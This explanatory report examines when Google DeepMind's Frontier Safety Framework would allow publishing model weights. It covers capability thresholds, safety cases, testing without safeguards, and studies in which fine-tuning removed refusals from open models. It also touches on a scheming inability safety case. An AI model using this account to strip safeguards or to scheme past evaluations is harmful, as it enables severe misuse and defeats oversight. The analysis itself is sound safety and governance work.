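# Deciding whether to release a model's weights under Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

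## Open weights, safeguards and capability levels

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, Mistral, Google and several Chinese companies release such models, which has made capable AI cheaper and easier to adapt. The practice also raises a safety concern, because anyone who downloads a model gains control over the safeguards its developer built in to prevent harmful use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, bases the level of protection a model needs on how dangerous its capabilities are.

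Google DeepMind's reasoning is set out in two documents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) presents a research plan for artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's rules for severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

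### Using a model and holding one

A trained language model is stored as a list of numbers, called weights or parameters. There are billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, the developer sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the file, the software to run it and enough computing power can use the model.

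Most people use AI models without having a copy of the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers run the model and send back the answer. Google offers its Gemini models this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card lists the app, the API and several business products as channels, all with terms of use and no need for special hardware. Because every request goes through the company, it can log what people ask, block an answer, close an account or replace the model with a corrected one. Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, recently reported that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported accounts, and CBS News points out that it could do so partly because Claude ran on a system Anthropic oversaw.

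The developer has no such view of a copy on someone else's machine, and the holder can also change its weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. It costs far less than the original training because it starts from a finished model. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts, and the same procedure can teach a model to answer questions it used to refuse.

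Open weights differ from open source, though people often use the terms interchangeably. CBS News reserves "open source" for models whose source code is public, and notes that some, such as the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot, are both. Researchers at the security company F5 apply a stricter standard. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes their complaint that Chinese open-weight models mostly come without their training data and with no assurance about how their makers trained them. These omissions matter a good deal to a user who wants to know what a model learned in training, but much less for misuse, since an attacker can run and fine-tune a model without seeing the data or code that produced it.

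### Which safeguards a download leaves behind

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are part of the weights. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then use safety post-training to teach the model, through examples, to decline harmful requests. Shah and colleagues also discuss capability suppression, which tries to remove a dangerous skill altogether. They think it has been technically elusive so far and may damage useful skills too much to be practical.

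Other safeguards are programs and procedures that the provider runs around the model. Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model that Google announced on 30 September 2026, has many of these. The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list model training separately from safeguards at inference time (when the model produces an answer), account enforcement after launch, and a trusted access programme. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi describes the safeguards in more detail: classifiers that check text for signs of danger, fixed pattern-matching rules, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and penalties against the accounts of people who misuse it.

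Because these layers sit outside the weights, a provider can set them differently for different people. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Google told reporters it would give Argon "without cyber guardrails" to trusted cyber defenders and its own internal teams. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* describes a rollout that starts with vetted defenders, then adds paying API customers and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan before wider access. A company can widen access in stages like these, and stop at any stage, only while it keeps the weights private.

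The outer layer of safeguards, made up of classifiers, account bans and identity checks, stays on the company's servers and has no effect on a copy of the model running elsewhere. The trained-in safeguards are part of the downloaded weights, so a freshly downloaded model may refuse a dangerous request exactly as the hosted version would. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". That is true of the provider's layers, but his other description, that people can bypass the safeguards, is more accurate for the trained-in ones. Shah and colleagues note that simple fine-tuning can often remove a number of safeguards.

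Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered by Help Net Security, recommends that organisations running open-weight models add their own input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight, since safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". This is sound advice for a bank or a hospital, but it does not stop someone who downloaded the model to get rid of the filters.

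Google divides protective measures into deployment mitigations and security mitigations. Deployment mitigations guard against misuse of a model through its intended service, and include both trained-in refusals and the monitoring, user checks and account moderation that the provider runs. Security mitigations keep the weights from being stolen, leaked or altered. They include limits on which employees can reach the weights, and hardened interfaces that let researchers work on a model without handling the file. Deployment mitigations depend on security, because a thief with the weights can remove them. For each of its misuse thresholds, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which takes level 2 of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. A developer who publishes the weights deliberately gives others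 the access that this security is meant to prevent.

### Capability thresholds

Shah and colleagues say that such mitigations are often costly and can restrict beneficial uses, so in their approach a developer first tests what a model can do without them and introduces them only if it finds dangerous capabilities. They also describe an "evidence dilemma". A developer can release a product with ordinary risks, watch what goes wrong and fix it, but cannot responsibly wait for a catastrophe before preparing against it. Precautions taken too early, however, rest on thin evidence and may turn out to be useless or harmful. Capability thresholds are a middle course between waiting and acting too early. The developer decides in advance which capabilities would justify the costly measures, tests for them as models improve, and uses forecasts to have the measures ready in time.

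Capability thresholds are common in the industry. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. It counted twelve developers with published policies of this type, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

Google's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the capability level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Shah and colleagues describe severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They decline to be more exact because they think society, not Google DeepMind, should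 decide what counts as severe. In April 2026 the company added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks that are significant but not severe, with proportionate mitigation. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL so that a fast-improving model does not reach the CCL unnoticed between rounds of tests.

The Framework has three misuse domains, each with one CCL.

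- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN): the model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in the scenarios Google has modelled, to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.
- Cyber: the model gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.
- Harmful manipulation: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with them, and additional expected harm at severe scale could reasonably result.

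Among the misuse domains, only CBRN also has a TCL. It covers the same low to medium resourced actors, but in cases where the likely attacks would do significant rather than severe harm. Google labels the manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, so of the three it is the weakest basis for a decision about a particular model. Another domain covers models that could speed up or automate AI research, or escape human oversight.

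In a footnote, Google says it measures the "additional" harm in these definitions against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore cross a CCL even if a rival's published model already offers the same help. Google takes other models into account later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

These levels were some way off when Google first published a Framework in May 2024, but they now affect actual products. In the October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi, Google writes that it cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching the cyber CCL and, for biological information, the CBRN CCL. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has reached them, but it means Google's strongest closed model may be near the point where deciding whether to release weights becomes hard.

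### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Developers increasingly write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to explain why they think a model is safe enough. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, citing tests in which evaluators tried and failed to get it to perform tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. In a control safety case, the developer accepts that the model is capable and argues that its safeguards hold, citing red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the company's own staff. They call the argument from safeguards "red teamed" when the danger is a malicious user and "control" when the danger is a model that works against its own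 developer. Both versions depend on the safeguards, so the name control safety case fits either.

Inability cases are open to dispute too, although they seem simpler. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Google DeepMind researchers built one for scheming, a risk other than misuse in which a model deceptively pursues aims its developer does not share. They tested Gemini models on skills that scheming would require and argued that a model that fails the tests very likely could not scheme successfully. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reported substantive new concerns that materially affect the argument's scope, and warned more generally that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a case that a developer writes about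 its own model.

The argument that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon still holds after its weights are published, provided the testers allowed for what a determined person could add by fine-tuning. A control case for a hosted model then loses most of its support, because the filters, monitors and account bans it relies on no longer apply. Google does not forbid release above a Critical Capability Level for this reason alone, and its Framework leaves room for publication where the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

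If a company misjudges a hosted model, it can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, and it bears much of the loss and embarrassment itself. It cannot recall published weights. If it has underestimated the model's capabilities, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the targets of an attack and the governments and hospitals that have to deal with the result. If it overestimates those capabilities and withholds the weights, the researchers, small firms and security teams who would have put the model to good use lose out.

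## What Google DeepMind's documents say about releasing weights

Google's documents discuss weights mostly as something to protect from theft, so readers have to piece together its position on publishing them. Shah and colleagues cite fine-tuning as a reason for developers to secure the weights. Google makes a similar point in the Framework's security section, and mentions open release only briefly, among the conditions for accepting a risk. These passages contain most of an argument against publishing a dangerous model, but the rules in them only partly follow that argument.

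### The argument in steps

Google states some of these steps outright and leaves the reader to infer the others.

1. A model at a misuse CCL could, without mitigations, help people cause severe harm. Google states this when it defines the levels.
2. Anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, whether trained into the model or deployed with it. Google states this in the section on security.
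3. Whoever removes the safeguards gains access to the dangerous capability. Google states this in the same sentence and mentions threat actors explicitly.
4. Publication gives the weights to everyone who wants them, including people who intend harm. This is an inference, though it follows from what publishing means.
5. A developer should offer such a model to outsiders only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Google states this as a condition on external deployment.
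6. Therefore a developer should not publish the weights of a model at a misuse CCL unless something other than its safeguards keeps the remaining risk acceptable. This conclusion is an inference.

The sentence about removing safeguards appears in a discussion of theft, but its wording also covers deliberate publication. Google refers to the "release or unauthorized modification" of weights, and "unauthorized" applies only to "modification". Elsewhere in the Framework, Google uses "open release" to mean publishing weights on purpose. The glossary also counts any release to people outside Google as an external deployment, so an open-weight model at a CCL needs the same internal approval as a chatbot at that level.

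Google's documents differ on how many safeguards someone with the weights can remove. The Framework says they "may" be able to remove "any" of them. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the Google DeepMind blog post that announced version 2.0, says "most". Shah and colleagues write only that fine-tuning can often remove a number of them, and cite a single 2023 paper. The argument works even with the weakest of these claims, because it requires only that people using the resources described in the CCL can remove enough protection to get the dangerous help. Experiments can test that, and the results may differ between safeguards.

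The danger of a model at a CCL is less certain than the definition suggests. In version 2.0, Google wrote that it had chosen its levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 omit this caveat, but the uncertainty remains. A model that barely reaches a conservative threshold may add little danger, so the argument against releasing its weights is weaker than for a model well past the threshold.

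Shah and colleagues define misuse broadly enough to include open models, since their examples of using a system to cause harm include modifying it. But neither their extended abstract nor their account of misuse risks gives a rule for releasing weights. Their chapter on misuse has a section called "Securing model weights", which covers access control, hardened environments and encrypted processing, but none of the chapter's headings concerns open release. When they discuss models that speed up AI research, they remark that weights and knowledge are hard to secure after an irreversible public release, which may worsen risks from which society cannot recover. This is a reason for caution, but they do not prohibit release because of it.

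### Which mitigations still work after publication

Shah and colleagues describe six kinds of protection against misuse. The table shows what each does while the developer hosts the model and what remains of it once the weights are public. The last column is an inference from how each measure works.

| Mitigation | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, including cleverly disguised ones | Comes with the download, but the holder can try to train it away |
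| Capability suppression | Tries to remove the dangerous skill itself | Comes with the download, and protects only if the holder cannot cheaply restore the skill |
| Monitoring | Detects misuse with classifiers, signals from inside the model or manual audits, so that the provider can respond | Stops, unless a company hosting its own copy adds monitoring |
| Access restrictions | Limit the model to vetted users and uses | Stop, because a licence can forbid misuse but cannot prevent it |
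| Security of the weights | Keeps outsiders and most employees away from the file | Ends for the published model, though it still protects unreleased ones |
| Societal readiness | Strengthens the likely targets, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly | Continues, because it does not depend on control of the model |

Shah and colleagues intend these measures to overlap, so that when one fails another catches the problem. Publishing the weights removes much of that overlap, because only the protection inside the weights remains. Anyone who has the weights can then try to defeat it in private for as long as they like, whereas someone who keeps trying on a hosted service risks setting off the monitors and losing their account.

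Capability suppression could in principle last, because an attacker can't unlock a skill the model lacks. But even if developers learn to suppress capabilities reliably, fine-tuning might restore a skill they believed they had removed.

Societal readiness is more robust, but a developer cannot achieve it alone. Software companies have to write patches, and the people who run hospitals, power stations and water systems have to install them, ideally before the model becomes public. Readiness also helps more in some fields than in others. Shah and colleagues say defence is especially difficult in biology, where they think research appears to strongly favour the attacker. Patching can blunt a cyber attack within days, but nothing comparable exists for a new pathogen.

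Releasing a model's weights changes which kind of safety case a developer can make. A control safety case draws its evidence from red teaming. Shah and colleagues say that current red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that researchers still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk. An attacker using a hosted model has to get past refusals, monitors and account bans, whereas the main obstacle with an open model is the cost of fine-tuning. Red teaming the hosted service therefore gives little evidence about the published version, and the developer has to rely mostly on an inability safety case to argue that the model is safe to publish.

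If testing shows that a model has reached neither a Critical nor a Tracked Capability Level, Google treats its significant and severe risks as acceptable for deployment, because the model should lack the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require. This basic rule applies to both hosted and open models, although a mistake is more serious with an open one.

Google sets alert thresholds a margin below each CCL. For a hosted model, it also checks new versions for meaningful gains in capability and can change its safeguards in response to what it sees after launch. Neither measure covers versions that other people make from published weights, so a margin wide enough for a hosted model may be too narrow for an open one. The Framework has no separate margin for open release.

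In version 1.0, Google counted any skills that reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning could produce as part of a model's capabilities. Version 3.1 calls for tests with suitable scaffolding (tools and software around the model), computing power and "other augmentations", but does not name fine-tuning there. Testers may still include it as one of the "other augmentations". The older wording was clearer about fine-tuning, which matters most for open weights.

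The Framework may not cover every open model. Google defines a frontier model partly as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models, so a much weaker open model might fall outside the definition. This matters for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Google says it may run preliminary checks on models away from the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not commit to doing so. This is reasonable while weaker models are harmless, but as the field improves, a model could be well behind Google's best and still have dangerous skills.

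### The conditions for accepting a risk

Version 3.1 still allows Google to proceed with a model that has reached a misuse threshold if Google finds the remaining risk acceptable. It sets one condition for deployment and another for security.

Before deploying a model, Google requires that safeguards and circumstances have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what comparable public models can do and how often people have misused similar models. If the model has reached a CCL, a safety case must support the judgement.

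A developer can satisfy the security condition by protecting the weights at the recommended level. The condition is also met if Google finds lesser protection adequate, for example because it matches the security that other companies apply to similar models. It is also met if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", which is the open-release exception.

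The Framework lists the two conditions without an "and" or an "or" between them, but they make most sense if both must hold. Google notes that the deployment condition applies only to external deployment, not to internal use or further development. That note would have no purpose if good security alone were enough for an external release.

The exception is odd given the security that Google recommends. For all three misuse domains, Google recommends Security Level 2+, with measures that may include background checks for employees with sensitive access, dedicated teams to watch for insider threats, simulated attacks by sophisticated hackers and staff ready to respond at any hour. Under the exception, Google could instead give the same weights to everyone. A company can reasonably guard some models and publish others, but Google has already concluded that theft of a model at a misuse CCL would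 be serious enough to justify these measures.

Google's reasons for choosing Level 2+ also make the exception easier to defend in some domains than in others. For CBRN threats, it says a leak could be highly damaging because some of these threats are so hard to defend against. It does not recommend stronger security, because the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to seriously attempt theft. This reasoning depends on theft being difficult, but if the weights were published, the same people could easily download them.

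In cyber security, Google argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the harm from stolen weights, and that tighter security might slow innovation by more than its benefits justify. Much of this also applies to publishing weights, because defenders would get the model too. For harmful manipulation, Google says that harm would develop more slowly and that social defences may be possible. The exception is therefore hardest to justify for CBRN, where Google's own reasoning supports it least.

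Google sets no capability level at which the exception stops applying. It repeats the clause for models that speed up or automate AI research, for which it recommends Security Levels 3 and 4. It warns that unrestricted access to a model that can fully automate AI research could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against the systems that follow. Google might well never find that the benefits of publishing such a model outweigh the risks, but the Framework leaves that judgement for later instead of ruling out publication.

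### Whether an open release could meet both conditions

The clause about the benefits of open release appears only in the security condition. On a plain reading, even if Google decided that releasing the weights would do a great deal of good, it would still have to show that the remaining deployment risk is acceptable. Most of the considerations Google lists for that judgement count against an open release.

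Safeguards give little protection once a holder can remove them. Google also asks how likely people are to circumvent or deactivate the safeguards and whether the model may become more capable after the assessment. Both are harder to limit when anyone can fine-tune a copy. Google recognises that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large public ones, and publishing the weights is the widest deployment possible. The case for release may be stronger if people have rarely tried to misuse comparable models. But much of that evidence will come from hosted services, where the provider can see what people attempt, and it may be a poor guide to how people use downloaded copies.

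The strongest remaining argument for release is that people can already get similar help elsewhere. If comparable public models have few mitigations, Google considers its own deployment likely to add little risk. That added risk is hard to measure, but some hypothetical cases show how the rule would work.

Suppose a rival has already published the weights of a model that is as good at cyber attacks as Google's, and users can easily remove the rival model's safeguards. Google could argue that its own release would add little danger, which would satisfy the deployment condition. It could also satisfy the security condition by pointing out that the rival's weights have no security. Google would then not need the open-release exception.

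Suppose no comparable model is public, but an open release would greatly help universities and small security firms. Google could use the exception to satisfy the security condition, but neither the safeguards nor other public models would do much to meet the deployment condition. On the plain reading, Google should not publish the weights, however large the benefits.

The exception matters when one of the two conditions holds without the other. Suppose a rival offers an equally capable model through a weakly guarded API but keeps its weights secure. Google could say that its own release adds little risk, since people can already get dangerous help from the rival's service. It could not say that its security matches the rival's, so it would need the exception. But the comparison is misleading, because the rival can improve its filters or shut the service down, and no one else can fine-tune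 its model without permission. Google's published model would offer the same help permanently and in a form that others could strengthen. Google refers only to other "publicly available" models, without distinguishing between those people can use and those they can download, and that distinction should count heavily in a decision about open weights.

A looser reading would give benefits more influence. Google also says in a general note that mitigations should be proportionate to a model's risk and should balance safety with innovation. It might use this note to tolerate more deployment risk when a release has large benefits, which would make the two conditions harder to tell apart. The Framework gives no example of an open release that would show which reading Google intends.

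Shah and colleagues offer some support for flexibility. They argue that giving up the benefits of advanced AI requires significant evidence, and call for careful cost-benefit analysis where safety measures would limit those benefits. An absolute ban on publishing any model above a CCL would fit poorly with this view, especially if Google has set the levels conservatively. But a company that weighs costs and benefits in this way should still explain how it did so.

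Google DeepMind's approach also depends on other companies behaving in a similar way. Shah and colleagues note that if one developer protects its models and others do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Google DeepMind calls security a collective-action problem because one company's efforts lose much of their value unless the whole field makes them. This is a fair reason not to demand burdensome restraint from Google alone, but it applies equally to Google's own choices. If Google is the first to publish the weights of a model at a given capability level, it weakens the protection other companies provide and gives them a reason to relax their standards.

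### How the rules changed from version to version

The central warning about releasing weights has barely changed since 2024. The rules around it have changed considerably.

| Version | Effect of releasing weights | Open-release exception | Recommended security for misuse CCLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | May allow removal of any safeguards | None | Google's own scale of five levels, not yet matched to particular CCLs |
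| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Same | A possible reason to adjust the recommended security | RAND level 2 for CBRN and cyber |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Same | Also among the criteria for accepting risk, introduced by "if, for example" | Level 2, now including harmful manipulation |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Same, with unauthorised modification added | Same two places, but without "for example" | Level 2+ |

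The exception therefore first appeared in version 2.0, in February 2025. Google does not explain in these documents why it added the clause. Google DeepMind's announcement of version 2.0 lists the new security recommendations, a revised procedure for deployment mitigations and an approach to deceptive AI systems, but does not mention open release. A plausible explanation is that the new security recommendations made an exception necessary. Version 1.0 described possible security levels but left matching them to CCLs for later. Version 2.0 recommended a level for each CCL, and any open release above a CCL would have gone against that recommendation.

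Version 2.0 also weakened a commitment to pause. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if mitigations were not ready when a model reached the warning level, it would put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. Google said it aimed to ensure that no model with a critical capability was deployed without suitable mitigations. In version 2.0, it wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold, though both require internal approval before external deployment.

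Version 3.0 changed how Google treats other companies' models when setting security. Previously, Google could relax its recommendations for a model that was not meaningfully different from widely available ones, provided those had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.0, Google dropped that condition and instead compares the model to public models that have weaker security. A developer could meet the newer test by pointing to a rival's published model that had already helped someone carry out a serious attack.

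Some changes made the Framework stricter. In version 3.0, Google removed its earlier warning, from version 2.0, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies did the same. In version 3.1, it raised its recommended security for misuse CCLs, added the lower CBRN threshold for significant harm, and removed "for example" from the introduction to its risk-acceptance conditions. Removing "for example" makes it harder for Google to argue that the listed conditions are illustrations and that others might be acceptable.

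These changes did not alter the open-release exception, so the gap between the protection Google recommends and the protection it can waive for an open release has grown since the exception first appeared.

### Who decides

Google assesses whether the exception applies, but the Framework does not specify which benefits count, what evidence Google needs or how large the advantage must be. Google admits that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. Weighing the benefits of openness adds a second uncertain judgement. There is no obvious common scale for comparing the number of researchers who would use a model with the chance that one of its users might build a weapon.

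In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI, giving a personal view, welcomes the Framework's new lower thresholds and stronger security but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The commentary finds the governance section thin because it does not identify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google says it may involve outside experts as needed, but does not specify when or what information they will receive. The commentary also asks Google to explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm, since little else separates the two thresholds.

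The author makes this criticism of the Framework as a whole and does not discuss the open-release exception. The criticism applies especially well to that exception because Google cannot recall published weights, so outside scrutiny would be most useful before publication.

Version 2.0 of the Framework named some of the bodies that might approve a response when a model reached an alert threshold, including the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function" and describes legal, compliance and safety reviews in general terms. The same councils may still do this work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the Framework who would approve an open release.

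Google has to make some judgements internally, because it has information about its models that outsiders lack and it would be unwise to publish every detail of a test for biological or cyber misuse. It could still publish a summary of its reasoning and ask qualified outsiders to examine the confidential evidence. The GovAI author points to Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. A similar commitment from Google would let outside reviewers check whether it had compared the right models and considered what people could do by fine-tuning Google's own models.

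It is unclear how the Framework's provision for informing governments applies to open release. Google aims to share information with the authorities when a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A published model at a CCL could fit that description if people can easily remove its safeguards, though Google might argue that similar models are already available or that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The provision does not require Google to notify anyone before publishing, so the authorities could learn of that reasoning only after the weights were public.

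## Testing a model as it would be without its safeguards

Before Google can judge whether the risk of a release is acceptable, it has to find out whether the model has reached one of its capability levels, and the result depends on which version of the model it tests. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens will score close to zero on questions about them. That score is useful evidence about a hosted service, where every user meets the same refusals, but weak evidence about published weights. The first step in a release decision is therefore worst-case testing, which means building the version that a capable adversary would end up with, keeping it in-house and measuring what it can do.

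Shah and colleagues recommend something close to this for all models. They say that to find an upper bound on risk, evaluators should test models whose capabilities aren't suppressed by mitigations, because fine-tuning easily undoes those mitigations. An inability safety case has to establish what the model could do if it complied with dangerous requests, whereas testing with the safeguards on shows how often it complies.

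Developers of open models have often tested them with their safeguards in place, when they should have tested them without. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point to the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no sign in the disclosures of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek that any of them had tested a model after removing its safeguards. Meta reported that it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but published neither its methods nor its results.

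### Removing refusals and training in skill

An adversary who has the weights can remove the model's refusals, so that it uses knowledge it already had to answer requests it used to decline. They can also train the model to be better at a dangerous task than it was at release. A developer needs to assess these two changes separately, because they differ in cost and in how widely they are likely to spread.

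Removing refusals takes little effort, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note. A developer should assume this will happen to any popular release. Training a model to gain new skills takes expertise, suitable data and a lot of computing power. It can also happen without bad intent, since fine-tuning a model for ordinary biology or network security may improve abilities that an attacker could use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the main concern is the highly motivated minority.

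In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Google's CBRN threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources, so evaluators who tested only what such actors could do by themselves would miss the help they could get from a stronger group's modified copy.

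A model with its refusals removed will probably spread more widely than one trained to assist with weapons, because people have harmless reasons to share a model that refuses less, while a group that has trained a model for weapons work has good reason to keep it secret. A cautious developer would assume that everyone will have the version without refusals, that well-resourced groups will have the weapons-trained version, and that the weapons-trained version may leak. Fewer groups can afford to run and fine-tune the largest models, though computing costs may fall during the years in which the weights circulate.

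A developer also can't assume that a skill missing at release will stay missing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning almost entirely restored abilities developers had tried to keep out of some biological models by filtering their training data, though this took more computing power for larger models.

### Eliciting what a model can do

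Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators may rephrase the task, give the model tools, let it reason for longer or fine-tune it. Shah and colleagues set the target as the score a model could reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out.

The tasks are substitutes for the real harm, because it would be unethical to check whether a model helps an amateur build a weapon by letting one try to build it. Shah and colleagues describe several types of test. Multiple-choice tests measure relevant knowledge with little effort. In open-ended tests, a person grades the model's written answers, and in agent tests, the model has to carry out a task with software tools. A human uplift trial measures how far people get with a difficult task when the model helps them, which comes closest to what the capability levels describe. Shah and colleagues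 prefer tests that record gradual progress to tests with a single pass mark, because they show when a model is approaching a threshold.

Good elicitation can greatly change a result. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cyber security benchmark up to twentyfold, mainly by letting the model use tools and write out its reasoning. An evaluator who tested the same model without tools would have concluded that it was nearly useless to an attacker.

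It is less clear when to stop, because there is always some further way to raise a score. Shah and colleagues treat the right amount of effort as an open question. They consider a conservative rule that the developer should put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for the quality of the work. They reject it as probably too cautious and a poor use of effort. Rejecting it seems reasonable for a hosted model, since the developer can test again when a new technique appears. The rule is easier to defend for an open release, because the developer has one chance to get the answer right and outsiders can go on improving the model for years.

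### Why an open release needs a wider buffer

Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level (CCL). When a model reaches the alert threshold below a CCL, Google assesses the remaining distance and prepares a response. If the model is still far from the CCL, the response may be to set a new alert threshold. The distance between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. Shah and colleagues note that developers express this buffer either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how much more training a model has had.

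These arrangements assume that the developer can still control the model after testing it. Google says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress makes the buffer too small. Neither step would help once the weights are public. The published weights don't change, but the tools and training methods people apply to them improve, so the model becomes more useful to an attacker over time.

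A rough inequality shows the difference. For a release to remain below a capability level, a developer needs

C + F + T < L

where L is the capability level, C is what the model can do at release once its refusals are gone, F is what an adversary could add through further training with current methods, and T is what later tools and methods will add. Capabilities do not lie on one scale that allows exact addition, so this is only a way of organising the question. Worst-case testing can measure C and estimate F, but nobody can measure T in advance. With a hosted model, T only has to cover the months until the next assessment. With an open model it has to cover the whole period in which people might still want to misuse it.

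Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers set more conservative triggers for open-weight models, so that an open model counts as having crossed a threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. They leave the size of the difference to an overall judgement that also considers the range of likely attackers and society's ability to absorb harm. They also want developers to test again after a significant change in the training data, the model's tools or the form of release. Under that rule, a company that had cleared a model for its own API would have to test it again before publishing the weights.

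Comparing the model with other models is a separate step of the decision and cannot replace an estimate of what the model itself could become. Newer models may overtake it before better tools make it dangerous, in which case its weights would add little risk and a wide buffer might seem unnecessary. But a developer that chose a narrower buffer for this reason would be relying on other companies to publish more dangerous models, which is a strange basis for calling its own release safe.

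Google accepts part of this reasoning. It acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so it says evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to try much harder than it does. It has no similar reason for confidence in the misuse domains, where an attacker may care far more about one narrow skill than Google's evaluators do.

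### What refusals hide in larger models

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured the effect of removing refusals from ten open models. Five were Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five were Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The "safety gap" in their title is the difference between a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards and without them.

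The estimate of dangerous capability was the product of two numbers. The first was accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biology, chemistry and cyber security. The second was the rate at which the model complied with openly harmful requests, measured with a new set of about 1,100 questions and an automated grader. A model that answered 85% of the knowledge questions correctly but complied with only 5% of harmful requests would score about 0.04. If its compliance rose to 95%, it would score about 0.81.

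On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from below 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. With safeguards in place, the combined score stayed below 0.05 for most sizes, except that the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often even then. Without safeguards, the score rose with model size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

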